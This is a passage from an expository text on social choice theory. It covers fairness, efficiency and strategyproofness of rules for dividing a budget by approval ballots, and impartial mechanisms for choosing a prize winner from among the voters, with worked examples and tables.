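| Random priority | 46.7 | 20 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 63.3 | 36.7 | 46.7 |
| Egalitarian | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Nash product | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 |

Project a has three approvals and the others have two each. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, voters 1, 2 and 5 therefore each put their 20 percent on a. Voter 3 divides 20 percent between b and c, and voter 4 divides 20 percent between b and d.

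Dividing the money equally between a and b is optimal under the egalitarian rule, because it gives every voter a utility of one half and no distribution can give everyone more. Voters 1 and 4 like no project in common and together like all four, so their utilities always add up to 1.

The Nash product rule also uses only a and b. If a gets the share s, the product of the five utilities is s³(1 − s)², which is largest at s = 3/5.

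The second and third rules are inefficient on these ballots because they spend money on both c and d. If we move one percent of the budget from c to a and one percent from d to b, voters 1 to 4 keep the same utility and voter 5 gains. Starting from the conditional utilitarian result, we can repeat this until a has 70 percent and b has 30 percent.

### What counts as a fair share

How much a rule should guarantee to minorities is a matter of degree. These four conditions are common, with n the number of voters:

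- *Positive share.* Every voter has a utility above zero.
- *Individual fair share.* Every voter has a utility of at least 1/n.
- *Group fair share.* For any group of s voters, the projects that at least one member likes receive at least s/n of the budget in total.
- *Average fair share.* If s voters all like some project, their average utility is at least s/n.

The utilitarian rule violates even positive share, since voters 3 and 4 get nothing. The egalitarian rule guarantees individual fair shares but ignores group size. If nine voters like only a and one likes only b, it gives each project half the budget. Under this rule, a voter whose ballot is the same as someone else's gains nothing by voting.

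The conditional utilitarian rule and random priority satisfy group fair share. The first does so by definition, because each voter's part of the budget goes to projects that voter likes. The rule is inefficient, but improving on its result can violate group fair share. For example, moving to 70 percent for a and 30 percent for b would leave voters 3 and 4, who are 40 percent of the electorate, with only 30 percent for all the projects they like. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023) point out, in a later talk with the same title as the 2021 paper, that every improvement on the conditional utilitarian result violates group fair share in this way.

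Of the five rules, only the Nash product rule satisfies average fair share. On the five ballots, this condition leaves no choice at all. Writing a, b, c and d for the shares, the three supporters of a must have a total utility of at least 3 × 3/5, and the two supporters of b at least 2 × 2/5:

3a + c + d ≥ 9/5 and 2b + c + d ≥ 4/5.

The left-hand sides add up to 2 + a, so a must be at least 3/5. That leaves at most 2/5 for the other projects, and the second inequality then holds only if b gets all of it.

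The Nash product rule also satisfies a condition called the core. No group of s voters could take s/n of the budget, divide it among projects as they wish, and make one member better off and none worse off than under the rule.

### Which rules are truthful

To test the rules, suppose voter 1, who likes a and c, reports only c. Every project then has two approvals.

| Rule | Voter 1's utility if honest | Voter 1's utility after reporting {c} |
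|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | 50% |
| Conditional utilitarian | 70% | 60% |
| Random priority | 63.3% | 60% |
| Egalitarian | 50% | 66.7% |
| Nash product | 60% | 66.7% |

Voter 1 gains from the lie under the last two rules. Under the egalitarian rule, voters 1, 4 and 5 now appear to like {c}, {b, d} and {a}. These sets don't overlap, so the worst-off voter can get at most one third. The rule gives a third to a, a third to c, and a sixth each to b and d. Voter 1 actually likes both a and c, and so gets two thirds instead of one half. The Nash product rule gives the same distribution. This is free-riding, as under Proportional Approval Voting, because a gets a share on account of voter 5 even when voter 1 reports only c.

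The first three rules are strategyproof. The utilitarian rule is approval voting with a lottery among tied alternatives, and random priority is an average of strategyproof rules.

Under the conditional utilitarian rule, an honest voter's own part of the budget goes entirely to projects they like, so they could gain only by redirecting other people's parts. Falsely approving a disliked project can move other people's money only toward that project, and leaving out a liked project can move it only away from that project, so neither change helps the voter.

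The conditional utilitarian rule and random priority are both strategyproof and give everyone something, but the conditional utilitarian rule wastes less utility. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that its total utility is never below that of random priority. Their bounds also imply that, with 1,000 voters, no other distribution can give every voter more than about 3.7 times the utility they get under the conditional utilitarian rule. For random priority, that factor is at least 24 in some cases. The conditional utilitarian rule is also easy to compute, while computing the exact shares under random priority is infeasible for large electorates.

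### No rule has all three properties

Each of the five rules lacks efficiency, strategyproofness or positive share. Researchers needed sixteen years to show that every other rule does too.

| | Fairness condition | Other conditions | Voters | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong, 2005 | Individual fair share | Anonymity, neutrality | At least 5 | At least 17 |
| Duddy, 2015 | Group fair share | Anonymity, neutrality | At least 5 | At least 4 |
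| Brandl, Brandt, Peters and Stricker, 2021 | Positive share | None | At least 6 | At least 4 |

In each row, no efficient and strategyproof rule meets the listed conditions. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong had already conjectured that no efficient and strategyproof rule satisfies positive share, but they could not determine whether anonymity and neutrality were necessary for the impossibility.

If we keep anonymity and neutrality, the result for positive share has a short proof, which Brandl, Brandt and colleagues gave in the 2023 talk. It uses the five ballots from above, except that voter 4 now really likes a and b:

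1. The honest ballots are {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c}, {a, b} and {a}. Swapping the names b and c has the same effect as exchanging the ballots of voters 1 and 4, so b and c must get equal shares.
2. Voter 3 likes only b and c and must get something, so both shares are positive. Since c gets money, voter 4 gets less than 100 percent.
3. Suppose voter 4 instead reports {b, d}. These are the ballots from the table. Projects c and d are now interchangeable and must get equal shares, and we have seen that it is inefficient to spend money on both. So a and b get the whole budget.
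4. Voter 4 likes both a and b and now gets 100 percent. The lie has worked.

The argument never uses the size of anyone's share, only whether it is zero, which is why such a weak fairness condition is enough.

Without anonymity and neutrality, steps 1 and 3 fail, because a rule may favour b over c for no reason. The four researchers instead used a SAT solver, as Peters had for committees. A SAT solver works with statements that are true or false, while shares can take infinitely many values. But whether a distribution satisfies efficiency and positive share depends only on which projects get money. The researchers therefore used a weaker form of strategyproofness that also depends only on this, forbidding just the lies that raise a voter's utility from less than 100 percent to exactly 100 percent. With four projects, a rule then has only fifteen possible sets of funded projects to choose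 from for each combination of ballots.

The proof starts from six voters with the ballots {b}, {c}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {c, d}. Positive share requires that b and c both get money, and efficiency rules out funding both a and d. If d gets nothing, it must still get nothing when voter 3 likes a, b and c instead of only a and b. Otherwise voter 3 could report {a, b} and have the whole budget go to alternatives they like. Long chains of such steps lead to a contradiction both when d gets nothing and when it gets something. The full proof uses 386 combinations of ballots.

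Efficiency, strategyproofness and group fair share are compatible in some small or simple elections. Call an alternative dominated if another one has all the same supporters and at least one more. The conditional utilitarian rule never gives money to a dominated alternative, so it is efficient whenever every mixture of undominated alternatives is efficient. According to *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022), Duddy proved that this is always true with at most four voters. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin also credit Duddy with the case of at most three alternatives, and they add the case where the alternatives lie on a line and each voter likes an unbroken range of them. A designer who divides a timetable among people with continuous free periods can therefore have all three properties.

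### Excluding voters from what they reject

Voter 1 gained by leaving a off their ballot because they could still enjoy a afterwards. For anonymous and neutral rules, the impossibility remains even if voters can lie only by leaving out alternatives they like. But the organiser can sometimes discourage this lie by shutting voters out of whatever they claim to dislike. A club can turn members away from meetings they said they couldn't attend, and a cable company can block channels, but a city can't easily keep someone out of a park.

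Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin call a rule excludable strategyproof if no voter can gain by lying under this threat. They prove that the egalitarian rule is excludable strategyproof, efficient and satisfies individual fair share. In the example, voter 1 reports {c} and loses access to a, so they get only the 33.3 percent that goes to c instead of the 50 percent they would get by being honest. Adding disliked alternatives doesn't help either, because it makes the voter look better off than they are, and the rule favours those who look worst off. Exclusion doesn't harm honest voters, since it only keeps them from alternatives they don't want.

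The Nash product rule fails this test. In an example with 36 voters and four alternatives, a voter who likes only *a* can raise its share from 41.6 to 41.8 percent by falsely approving *b* as well. Exclusion doesn't deter this voter, because their ballot still includes *a*.

A designer who can exclude people gets efficiency and truthfulness, but the rule treats nine like-minded voters as one. This may suit a club that must offer every member some training, but in a city budget larger groups should count for more. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin left open whether any efficient and excludable strategyproof rule gives groups of identical voters a share proportional to their size.

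### Measuring how much a lie can gain

If exclusion is impossible, a designer can accept some manipulation and try to limit the gain. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, measure this with the incentive ratio. It is the largest possible value of

(the voter's utility after a lie) / (the voter's utility if honest),

over all combinations of ballots, all voters and all lies. A ratio of 1 means that the rule is strategyproof. Voter 1's lie shows that the ratio of the egalitarian rule is at least (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3, and that of the Nash product rule at least (2/3)/(3/5) = 10/9.

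Aziz, Lederer and Vollen also study two rules under which each voter again controls 1/n of the budget. The *maximum payment rule* finds the project with the most approvals, gives it its supporters' entire shares, removes the project and those supporters, and repeats. The *fair utilitarian rule* starts the same way, but supporters of several tied projects divide their share among them. It then equally raises the weight of all voters who haven't spent their share until another project has as much weighted support as the first one had. Its supporters who still have their share spend it on that project, and the rule repeats this step.

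| Rule | Incentive ratio | Efficient? | Average fair share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | Yes | No, and some voters may get nothing |
| Conditional utilitarian | 1 | No | No, and the shortfall grows with the number of voters |
| Nash product | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Egalitarian | Grows with the number of projects | Yes | No, and the shortfall grows with the number of projects |
| Fair utilitarian | Grows with the number of voters | Yes | No, and the shortfall grows with the number of voters |
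| Maximum payment | Grows with the number of voters | No | Groups get at least half of what it requires |

The maximum payment rule can fail badly, as in this example with twenty voters. Seven voters like only a, three like a and b, eight like b and c, and two like only c. Ties go to a first.

| | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 35% | 55% | 10% |
| One of the last two voters reports {a, c} | 55% | 0% | 45% |

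If everyone is honest, b has the most approvals, and the eight voters who like b and c spend their money on b. The false approval ties a with b, and a wins the tie-break. The eight voters still have their money when the rule reaches c, so the liar's utility rises from 10 to 45 percent. For the egalitarian rule, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen construct a case with ten projects and sixteen voters in which a lie raises one voter's utility from 25 to 100 percent.

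### Why the Nash product rule limits the gain to a factor of two

Let p be the Nash distribution when voter i is honest and q the distribution after voter i lies. The proof that voter i can't do more than double their utility has three steps:

1. Since p maximises the product of the utilities, moving a little from p towards any other distribution can't increase the product. It follows that the ratios uⱼ(q)/uⱼ(p), added up over all n voters, come to at most n. The same is true for any other distribution in place of q.
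2. A single ballot can't do much damage to the others. Compare p with the distribution the rule would choose if voter i stayed at home. By step 1, the ratios for the other n − 1 voters add up to at most n, so their product is at most (n/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹, which is less than e ≈ 2.72. This holds whatever voter i reports. So voter i's lie can reduce the product of the others' utilities by at most a factor of e.
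3. If n − 1 ratios have a product of at least 1/e, their sum is at least (n − 1)e^(−1/(n − 1)), which is more than n − 2. By step 1, all n ratios together come to at most n, so less than 2 remains for voter i.

A group also can't lie in a way that more than doubles every member's utility. Both limits hold even when voters have more than two levels of preference. The proof works for any utility that is concave in the shares, which includes voters who value different projects by different amounts or who care less about adding money to a project the more it already has. But the theorem covers such voters only if the ballot lets them report these utilities, and not if they have to reduce many levels of preference to a set of approvals.

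### Whether another rule could do better

Aziz, Lederer and Vollen prove that the incentive ratio is at least 2 for each of three kinds of rule.

The first consists of all rules that satisfy average fair share. Suppose nine of twenty voters like only x, eight like y₁, y₂ and y₃, and each of the other three likes x and a different one of the y's. Average fair share guarantees the eight voters that the y's together get at least 40 percent of the budget. One of the y's gets at most a third of that money, so at least 26.7 percent of the budget goes to alternatives that the voter who likes x and this y doesn't like. If this voter drops x from their ballot, the rule must give 55 percent to x and 45 percent to that y. The whole budget then goes to alternatives the voter likes, which raises their utility by a factor of at least 1.36. With ten y's and 211 voters, the factor is at least 1.74, and it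 approaches 2 as the example grows.

The second kind applies a strictly concave function to each voter's utility and maximises the sum. The Nash product rule belongs here, since maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms. So does the rule that maximises the sum of uᵢ^0.99, which is not nearly strategyproof even though its objective is very close to the utilitarian sum. In one of the constructed cases, with eighteen voters, every project has exactly nine supporters, and any strictly concave function gives every voter a utility of 50 percent. One voter can then reach at least 90 percent by dropping a single liked project from their ballot.

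The third kind consists of efficient, anonymous and neutral rules that satisfy group fair share and whose result doesn't change when a project that gets no money is removed.

Rules outside these classes can have a lower ratio, but the known ones are unattractive. For example, a rule can split most of the budget equally among the projects and use the Nash product rule to divide the rest. With nine projects, using the Nash product rule for only a tenth of the budget lowers the ratio to between 6/5 and 4/3, but the other nine tenths is divided without regard to the ballots.

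### How often lies pay in simulations

An incentive ratio describes the worst case. To see what is typical, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen generated elections with ten projects and up to 100 voters. They used three models: voters approve each project at random, voters approve projects near them in a three-dimensional space, or voters approve the top part of a ranking that resembles other voters' rankings. For each election, they tried every false ballot for every voter and recorded the highest ratio any voter could achieve. For each model, the table covers 1,000 elections, each with 100 voters.

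| Rule | Elections in which somebody could gain | Average best ratio | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 100% | 1.11 to 1.18 | 1.60 |
| Fair utilitarian | 70% to 92% | 1.10 to 1.17 | 3.00 |
| Egalitarian | 97% to 100% | 1.73 to 1.74 | 2.80 |
| Maximum payment | 89% to 99% | 1.29 to 2.52 | 30 |

Under the Nash product rule, at least one of the 100 voters could nearly always gain, but even the voter with the most to gain typically gained less than a fifth. The fair utilitarian rule did about as well on average, but its worst case is far worse. Under the egalitarian rule, some voter could almost always free-ride by naming only the projects they liked that would otherwise get no money.

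These figures overstate the temptation in one respect, since a real voter would have to know all 99 other ballots to find the best lie. They also come from artificial ballots and elections in which only one person lies. If many voters hide their support for a popular project because they expect others to pay for it, the project may get too little money, even if there is a limit on how much each person can gain by lying.

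## Choosing a winner from among the voters

Many groups vote to choose one of their own members for a prize or a post, which gives members who want to win a reason not to vote for their strongest rivals. National team captains could vote for FIFA's best men's player of 2021, and both leading contenders were captains. Robert Lewandowski won with 48 votes to Lionel Messi's 44. Lewandowski had voted for Messi, but Messi had not voted for him. Cembrano, Fischer and colleagues (2022) remark in *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* that we can only guess at the two players' reasons.

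### Impartiality

A rule is impartial if a member's own ballot never affects whether that member wins. If the rule uses a lottery, the ballot must not affect the member's chance of winning. Members can't name themselves.

Plurality is not impartial, as an example with three members shows. Each names one other member, and ties go to the alphabetically first.

| a names | b names | c names | Nominations for a, b and c | Winner |
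|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, whom a considers best | c | a | 1, 0, 2 | c |
| b | c | a | 1, 1, 1 | a |

By naming b instead of c, a wins the prize.

Impartiality differs from strategyproofness under dichotomous preferences in what voters are asked to report. An honest approval ballot lists the outcomes the voter wants. *Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (Holzman and Moulin, 2013) assumes that each member has both a selfish preference and a disinterested opinion about who else deserves the prize, and members are asked to report the opinion. The selfish preference has at most two levels, since members care only about whether they win themselves. If members reported this preference on approval ballots, approval voting would be strategyproof but useless, because everyone who wanted the prize would name only themselves.

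A strategyproof rule makes the ballot that matches a voter's preference at least as good for that voter as any other. An impartial rule gives a member the same chance of winning whichever ballot they cast. Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, note that the two requirements are equivalent if members care only about their own chance of winning. Any ballot could be the honest one, so if naming b gave a member a better chance of winning than naming c, a member who considered c best would be tempted to name b. Even under an impartial rule, members who also want a friend to win may name the friend instead of the person they consider best.

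Requiring non-bossiness would be a mistake here, although it helped single out rules for alternatives on a line earlier. Members should be able to change who else wins without changing whether they win themselves.

### One nomination each

Some impartial rules are easy to find when every member nominates exactly one other member. Under *majority with default*, the designer picks a default winner and ignores that member's ballot. In a group of seven, anyone with at least four of the remaining six nominations wins. Otherwise the default member wins, even without any nominations. Only one member can have four of the six nominations, and members can't change their own totals, so nobody can affect whether they win.

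Another impartial rule gives the prize to whomever member 1 names. The winner always has at least one nomination, but member 1 can never win, even if everyone else names them.

Holzman and Moulin prove that every impartial rule has one of these two defects. They use two conditions:

- *Positive unanimity.* A member wins if all the others name them.
- *Negative unanimity.* A member whom nobody names doesn't win.

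| Rule for seven members | Positive unanimity | Negative unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Majority with default | Yes | No |
| Member 1 decides | No | Yes |

Suppose that under an impartial rule, everyone can win with some combination of ballots, and an extra nomination never makes a winner lose. Then the rule must sometimes give the prize to someone nobody nominated.

A designer also needs to know who cast each ballot. Tamura and Ohseto (2014) recall in *Impartial nomination correspondences* that an impartial rule with anonymous ballots always elects the same member.

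Holzman and Moulin's partition methods distribute influence more evenly than the two rules above. The designer divides the group into districts, such as research fields. A member becomes a local winner if an absolute majority of their district names them. If there are several local winners, the one with the most nominations from members who aren't local winners wins. A local winner can't prevent anyone else from becoming one, since at most one member per district can have a majority and only that district's ballots count towards it. If there is no local winner, a default member wins. The rule ignores the default member's ballot when it determines the local winners.

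### Any number of nominations

If members may name any number of others, including none, and the rule must always choose someone, no impartial rule can satisfy even negative unanimity. Holzman and Moulin give a short proof. Suppose everyone abstains and the rule chooses a. If a instead names b, impartiality requires that a still win, which violates negative unanimity because b has a nomination and a has none.

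Letting a rule choose nobody when there is little support for anyone is not enough to avoid this. Cembrano and colleagues prove that, for every deterministic impartial rule, there are ballots on which some member is nominated by everyone else, yet the rule chooses either nobody or a member without nominations.

We can check this by hand for three members. Suppose an impartial rule always chose someone with at least one nomination whenever two members named the same person. The rule might favour certain members, so we assign the names a, b and c at random before applying it. The resulting lottery is still impartial, still gives members without nominations no chance in these cases, and gives equal chances to members in the same position.

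| | a names | b names | c names | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, c | c | b | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 2 | b, c | c | nobody | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 3 | b, c | a, c | nobody | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 4 | b, c | a, c | a, b | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 or ⅓? |

In row 1, nobody names a, and b and c are in the same position, so b and c each have a chance of one half. In row 2, only c's ballot has changed, so c keeps that chance and b must have the other half. In row 3, only b's ballot has changed, so b keeps a chance of one half. Since a is now in the same position as b, a has the other half and c has no chance, although both other voters name c.

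In row 4, only c's ballot has changed, so c's chance must still be zero. But all three members are now in the same position, so each must have a chance of one third. These two requirements contradict each other, so no such rule can exist.

There is no contradiction if each member may name at most one other. The rule "choose anyone whom more than half of the members name, and otherwise nobody" is then impartial, and with three members it always chooses a member if both others name them. If ballots can contain several names, two members can pass the threshold together, as b and c do in row 1, and the rule has to choose between them without using either one's ballot.

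### The permutation mechanism

A lottery can avoid the worst of these failures. Alon, Fischer, Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed randomly splitting the group into voters and candidates and electing the candidate whom the most voters nominate. The most popular member is a candidate half the time, and on average half of their supporters are voters. The winner's expected number of nominations is therefore at least a quarter of the highest total.

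Fischer and Klimm improved on this with the permutation mechanism, which lets members be candidates first and voters later:

1. Put the members in random order. The first is the provisional winner, with a count of zero.
2. Go to the next member. Count their nominations from earlier members, but leave out the provisional winner's ballot.
3. If this number is at least as high as the provisional winner's count, the new member becomes the provisional winner. Their count now includes a nomination from the member they replaced, if there was one.
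4. Otherwise, the provisional winner stays.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the end of the order. The last provisional winner gets the prize.

Suppose a names c and d, b names a and c, c names d, and d names c. Then c has three nominations, d has two, a has one and b has none. Suppose also that the mechanism draws the random order b, a, d, c.

| Next member | Nominations in step 2 | Count to match | Provisional winner afterwards |
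|---|---|---|---|
| b | – | – | b, with 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | a, with 1 |
| d | 0 | 1 | a, with 1 |
| c | 2 | 1 | c, with 3 |

When the mechanism reaches d, it ignores a's nomination because a could still win. It counts a's nomination of c only after c has replaced a. The mechanism is impartial because it counts a member's ballot only when that member can no longer win.

The winner depends heavily on the order. With the order c, a, b, d, the mechanism elects d, because c comes first and the mechanism never counts c's nominations from later voters. Over all 24 possible orders, c wins 13 times, d seven times and a four times. The winner's expected number of nominations is 57/24, or about 2.4, which is 79 percent of the highest total.

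### How good the winner is

The permutation mechanism guarantees that the winner's expected number of nominations is at least half the highest total. No impartial rule can guarantee more if members may name any number of others. To see why, suppose a and b name each other and there are no other nominations. One of them, say b, wins with probability at most one half. If b withdraws the nomination of a, b's probability of winning stays the same because the rule is impartial, but b is now the only member with a nomination. The winner's expected number of nominations is then at most one half, while the highest total is one.

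The permutation mechanism does exactly this well when there is only one nomination, because the nominee wins only if the nominator comes earlier in the order.

It does better when the most popular member has many supporters. Suppose this member, x, has Δ supporters, spread evenly through the order, and wins only after at least a fraction t of the order has passed. This means that some rival has about tΔ nominations from earlier members. So x wins with probability 1 − t, and otherwise the winner has at least about tΔ nominations. The expected number is then at least

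(1 − t)Δ + t · tΔ = (1 − t + t²)Δ.

This is smallest at t = ½, where it equals ¾ of Δ. A stronger rival makes x less likely to win, but it is also a better winner when x loses.

The guarantees are higher if every member must name exactly one other. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023), in *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection*, prove that the permutation mechanism guarantees exactly two thirds in this case. They also obtain a slightly better guarantee by combining the mechanism with another lottery.

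| Share of the highest total | Any number of names, including none | Exactly one name |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation mechanism | ½ | ⅔ ≈ 0.667 |
| Best known rule | ½ | 2105/3147 ≈ 0.669 |
| Upper limit for every impartial rule | ½ | 76/105 ≈ 0.724 |

The upper limit of 76/105 comes from groups of seven. For very large groups, the known limit is close to ¾, so a rule designed for such groups might do better.

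Banning abstentions explains part of the difference between the two columns. If everybody has to name one person, the case with a single nomination can't arise. Either every member has one nomination, so that any choice is optimal, or somebody has at least two. In the journal version of *Optimal Impartial Selection*, Fischer and Klimm show that the permutation mechanism guarantees at least 67/108, about 0.62, when each member must name one or more people.

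Limiting each member to one nomination also helps if the designer has a prediction, perhaps from an outside expert, of who will get the most nominations. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) studies a version of the permutation mechanism that puts the predicted member last in the order. When each member names one other, this mechanism achieves the highest total if the prediction is right and at least half of it if the prediction is wrong. When members can name any number of others, a rule that achieves the highest total whenever the prediction is right can't guarantee any fixed share of it when the prediction is wrong. According to the paper, the best known guarantee for single nominations without a prediction is 2105/3147 of the highest total.

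### How many nominations the winner may lack

Deterministic rules are better judged by the largest possible gap between the highest total of nominations and the winner's total, with the winner's total taken as zero if the rule chooses nobody. The winner's share of the highest total is not informative, since the winner may have no nominations. In a group of n members, majority with default keeps the gap to at most n/2, rounded up.

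The Twin Threshold Mechanism of Cembrano and colleagues does much better in large groups. Starting with the most nominated member, it deletes the ballot of each member whose remaining nominations reach a lower threshold. It then chooses the member with the most remaining nominations if their total reaches an upper threshold, and otherwise chooses nobody. With suitable thresholds, members who could win can't affect which other ballots count.

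| Names per member | Largest gap, deterministic rules |
|---|---|
| At most one | At most √(8n) |
| At most a fixed number | Of order √n |
| Any number, including none | n − 1, and no rule does better |
| Any number, but at least one | n − 2, and no rule does better |

In a group of 800, √(8n) is 80. If each member names at most one other, the mechanism always chooses someone when any member has more than 80 nominations, and the winner has at most 80 fewer than the member with the most. If members may name any number of others, the gap can be as large as 799, and a rule that never chooses anybody is as good by this measure as any other deterministic rule.

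The guarantee gets gradually worse as members are allowed to name more people. For example, if each may name up to about √n others, the gap is of order n^(3/4). It isn't known whether √n is the best possible order for single nominations, since the proven lower bound for deterministic rules is only 3.

Lotteries avoid a gap of order n even when members may name any number of others. In *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees*, Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2019) propose a rule that draws a random jury, whose members can't win, and elects the member outside the jury with the most nominations from it. The expected gap is of order n^(2/3)(ln n)^(1/3). When each member names exactly one other, a related lottery reduces the expected gap to order √n, so the known guarantee is again better for single nominations.

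### Why more names make the task harder

When voters have dichotomous preferences, letting them name several alternatives makes strategyproof rules possible. When the winner is chosen from among the voters, a longer ballot only adds cases where impartiality must hold, just as allowing more preferences adds conditions for strategyproofness. It doesn't help voters express their selfish preferences, which the rule ignores anyway.

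If each of three members must name exactly one other, a member has two possible ballots and the other two members can vote in four ways, so impartiality imposes four conditions for each member. If members may name any number of others, each has four possible ballots, which form six pairs, and the others can vote in sixteen ways, so there are 96 conditions for each member. The contradiction in the table above arose from just three such changes of ballot, each involving a ballot that named two others or nobody.

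A designer can always turn a rule for any number of names into a rule for single names by accepting only ballots with one name. The rule remains impartial, and its worst case can't get worse, because the restriction only removes possible combinations of ballots. The reverse doesn't work, because a rule for single names doesn't define a winner for other ballots.

Longer ballots also affect how the thresholds in the Twin Threshold Mechanism work. If 800 members name at most one person each, no more than 20 of them can have 40 or more nominations. Deleting those members' ballots removes at most 20 nominations from anyone else. If members may name everyone, all 800 could reach the threshold, and deleting every contender's ballot could leave none to count.

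These guarantees compare the winner with the member who has the most nominations on the ballots cast. They don't show that single nominations identify the most deserving member. If several members deserve the prize, a voter who can name only one leaves out much of what they know, and a designer may accept a weaker guarantee to get that information.

### Allowing several winners

If the group can award more than one prize, both of Holzman and Moulin's unanimity conditions become compatible with impartiality. Tamura and Ohseto propose *plurality with runners-up* for single nominations. The rule chooses everyone with the most nominations. If only one member has the most, it also chooses anyone who is one nomination behind and nominated the leader, because this runner-up would tie for the lead if their own ballot were not counted.

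In the first example, c has two nominations and a has one, and a named c, so a and c both win. If a names b instead, all three members tie and win. Either way, a gets a prize, so it has no reason to avoid naming c.

Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023), in *Optimal Impartial Correspondences*, extend this idea to longer ballots. For each member, their rule deletes that member's ballot and checks whether the member would then be in first place, with ties broken by a fixed order. Everyone who passes this test wins. If members may name up to d others, there are at most d + 1 winners, so a group that allows five names each may need six prizes. All winners are within one nomination of the highest total.

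If at most k prizes can be awarded, where k is at least 2, a modified rule ensures that every winner is within ⌊(n − 2)/(k − 1)⌋ + 1 nominations of the highest total, however many names members may list. With 20 members and at most four prizes, for example, every winner has at most seven fewer nominations than the leader. Cembrano and colleagues don't know whether this is the best possible tradeoff, but they prove that no impartial rule can always give prizes only to members with the highest total, even if it may award any number of prizes.
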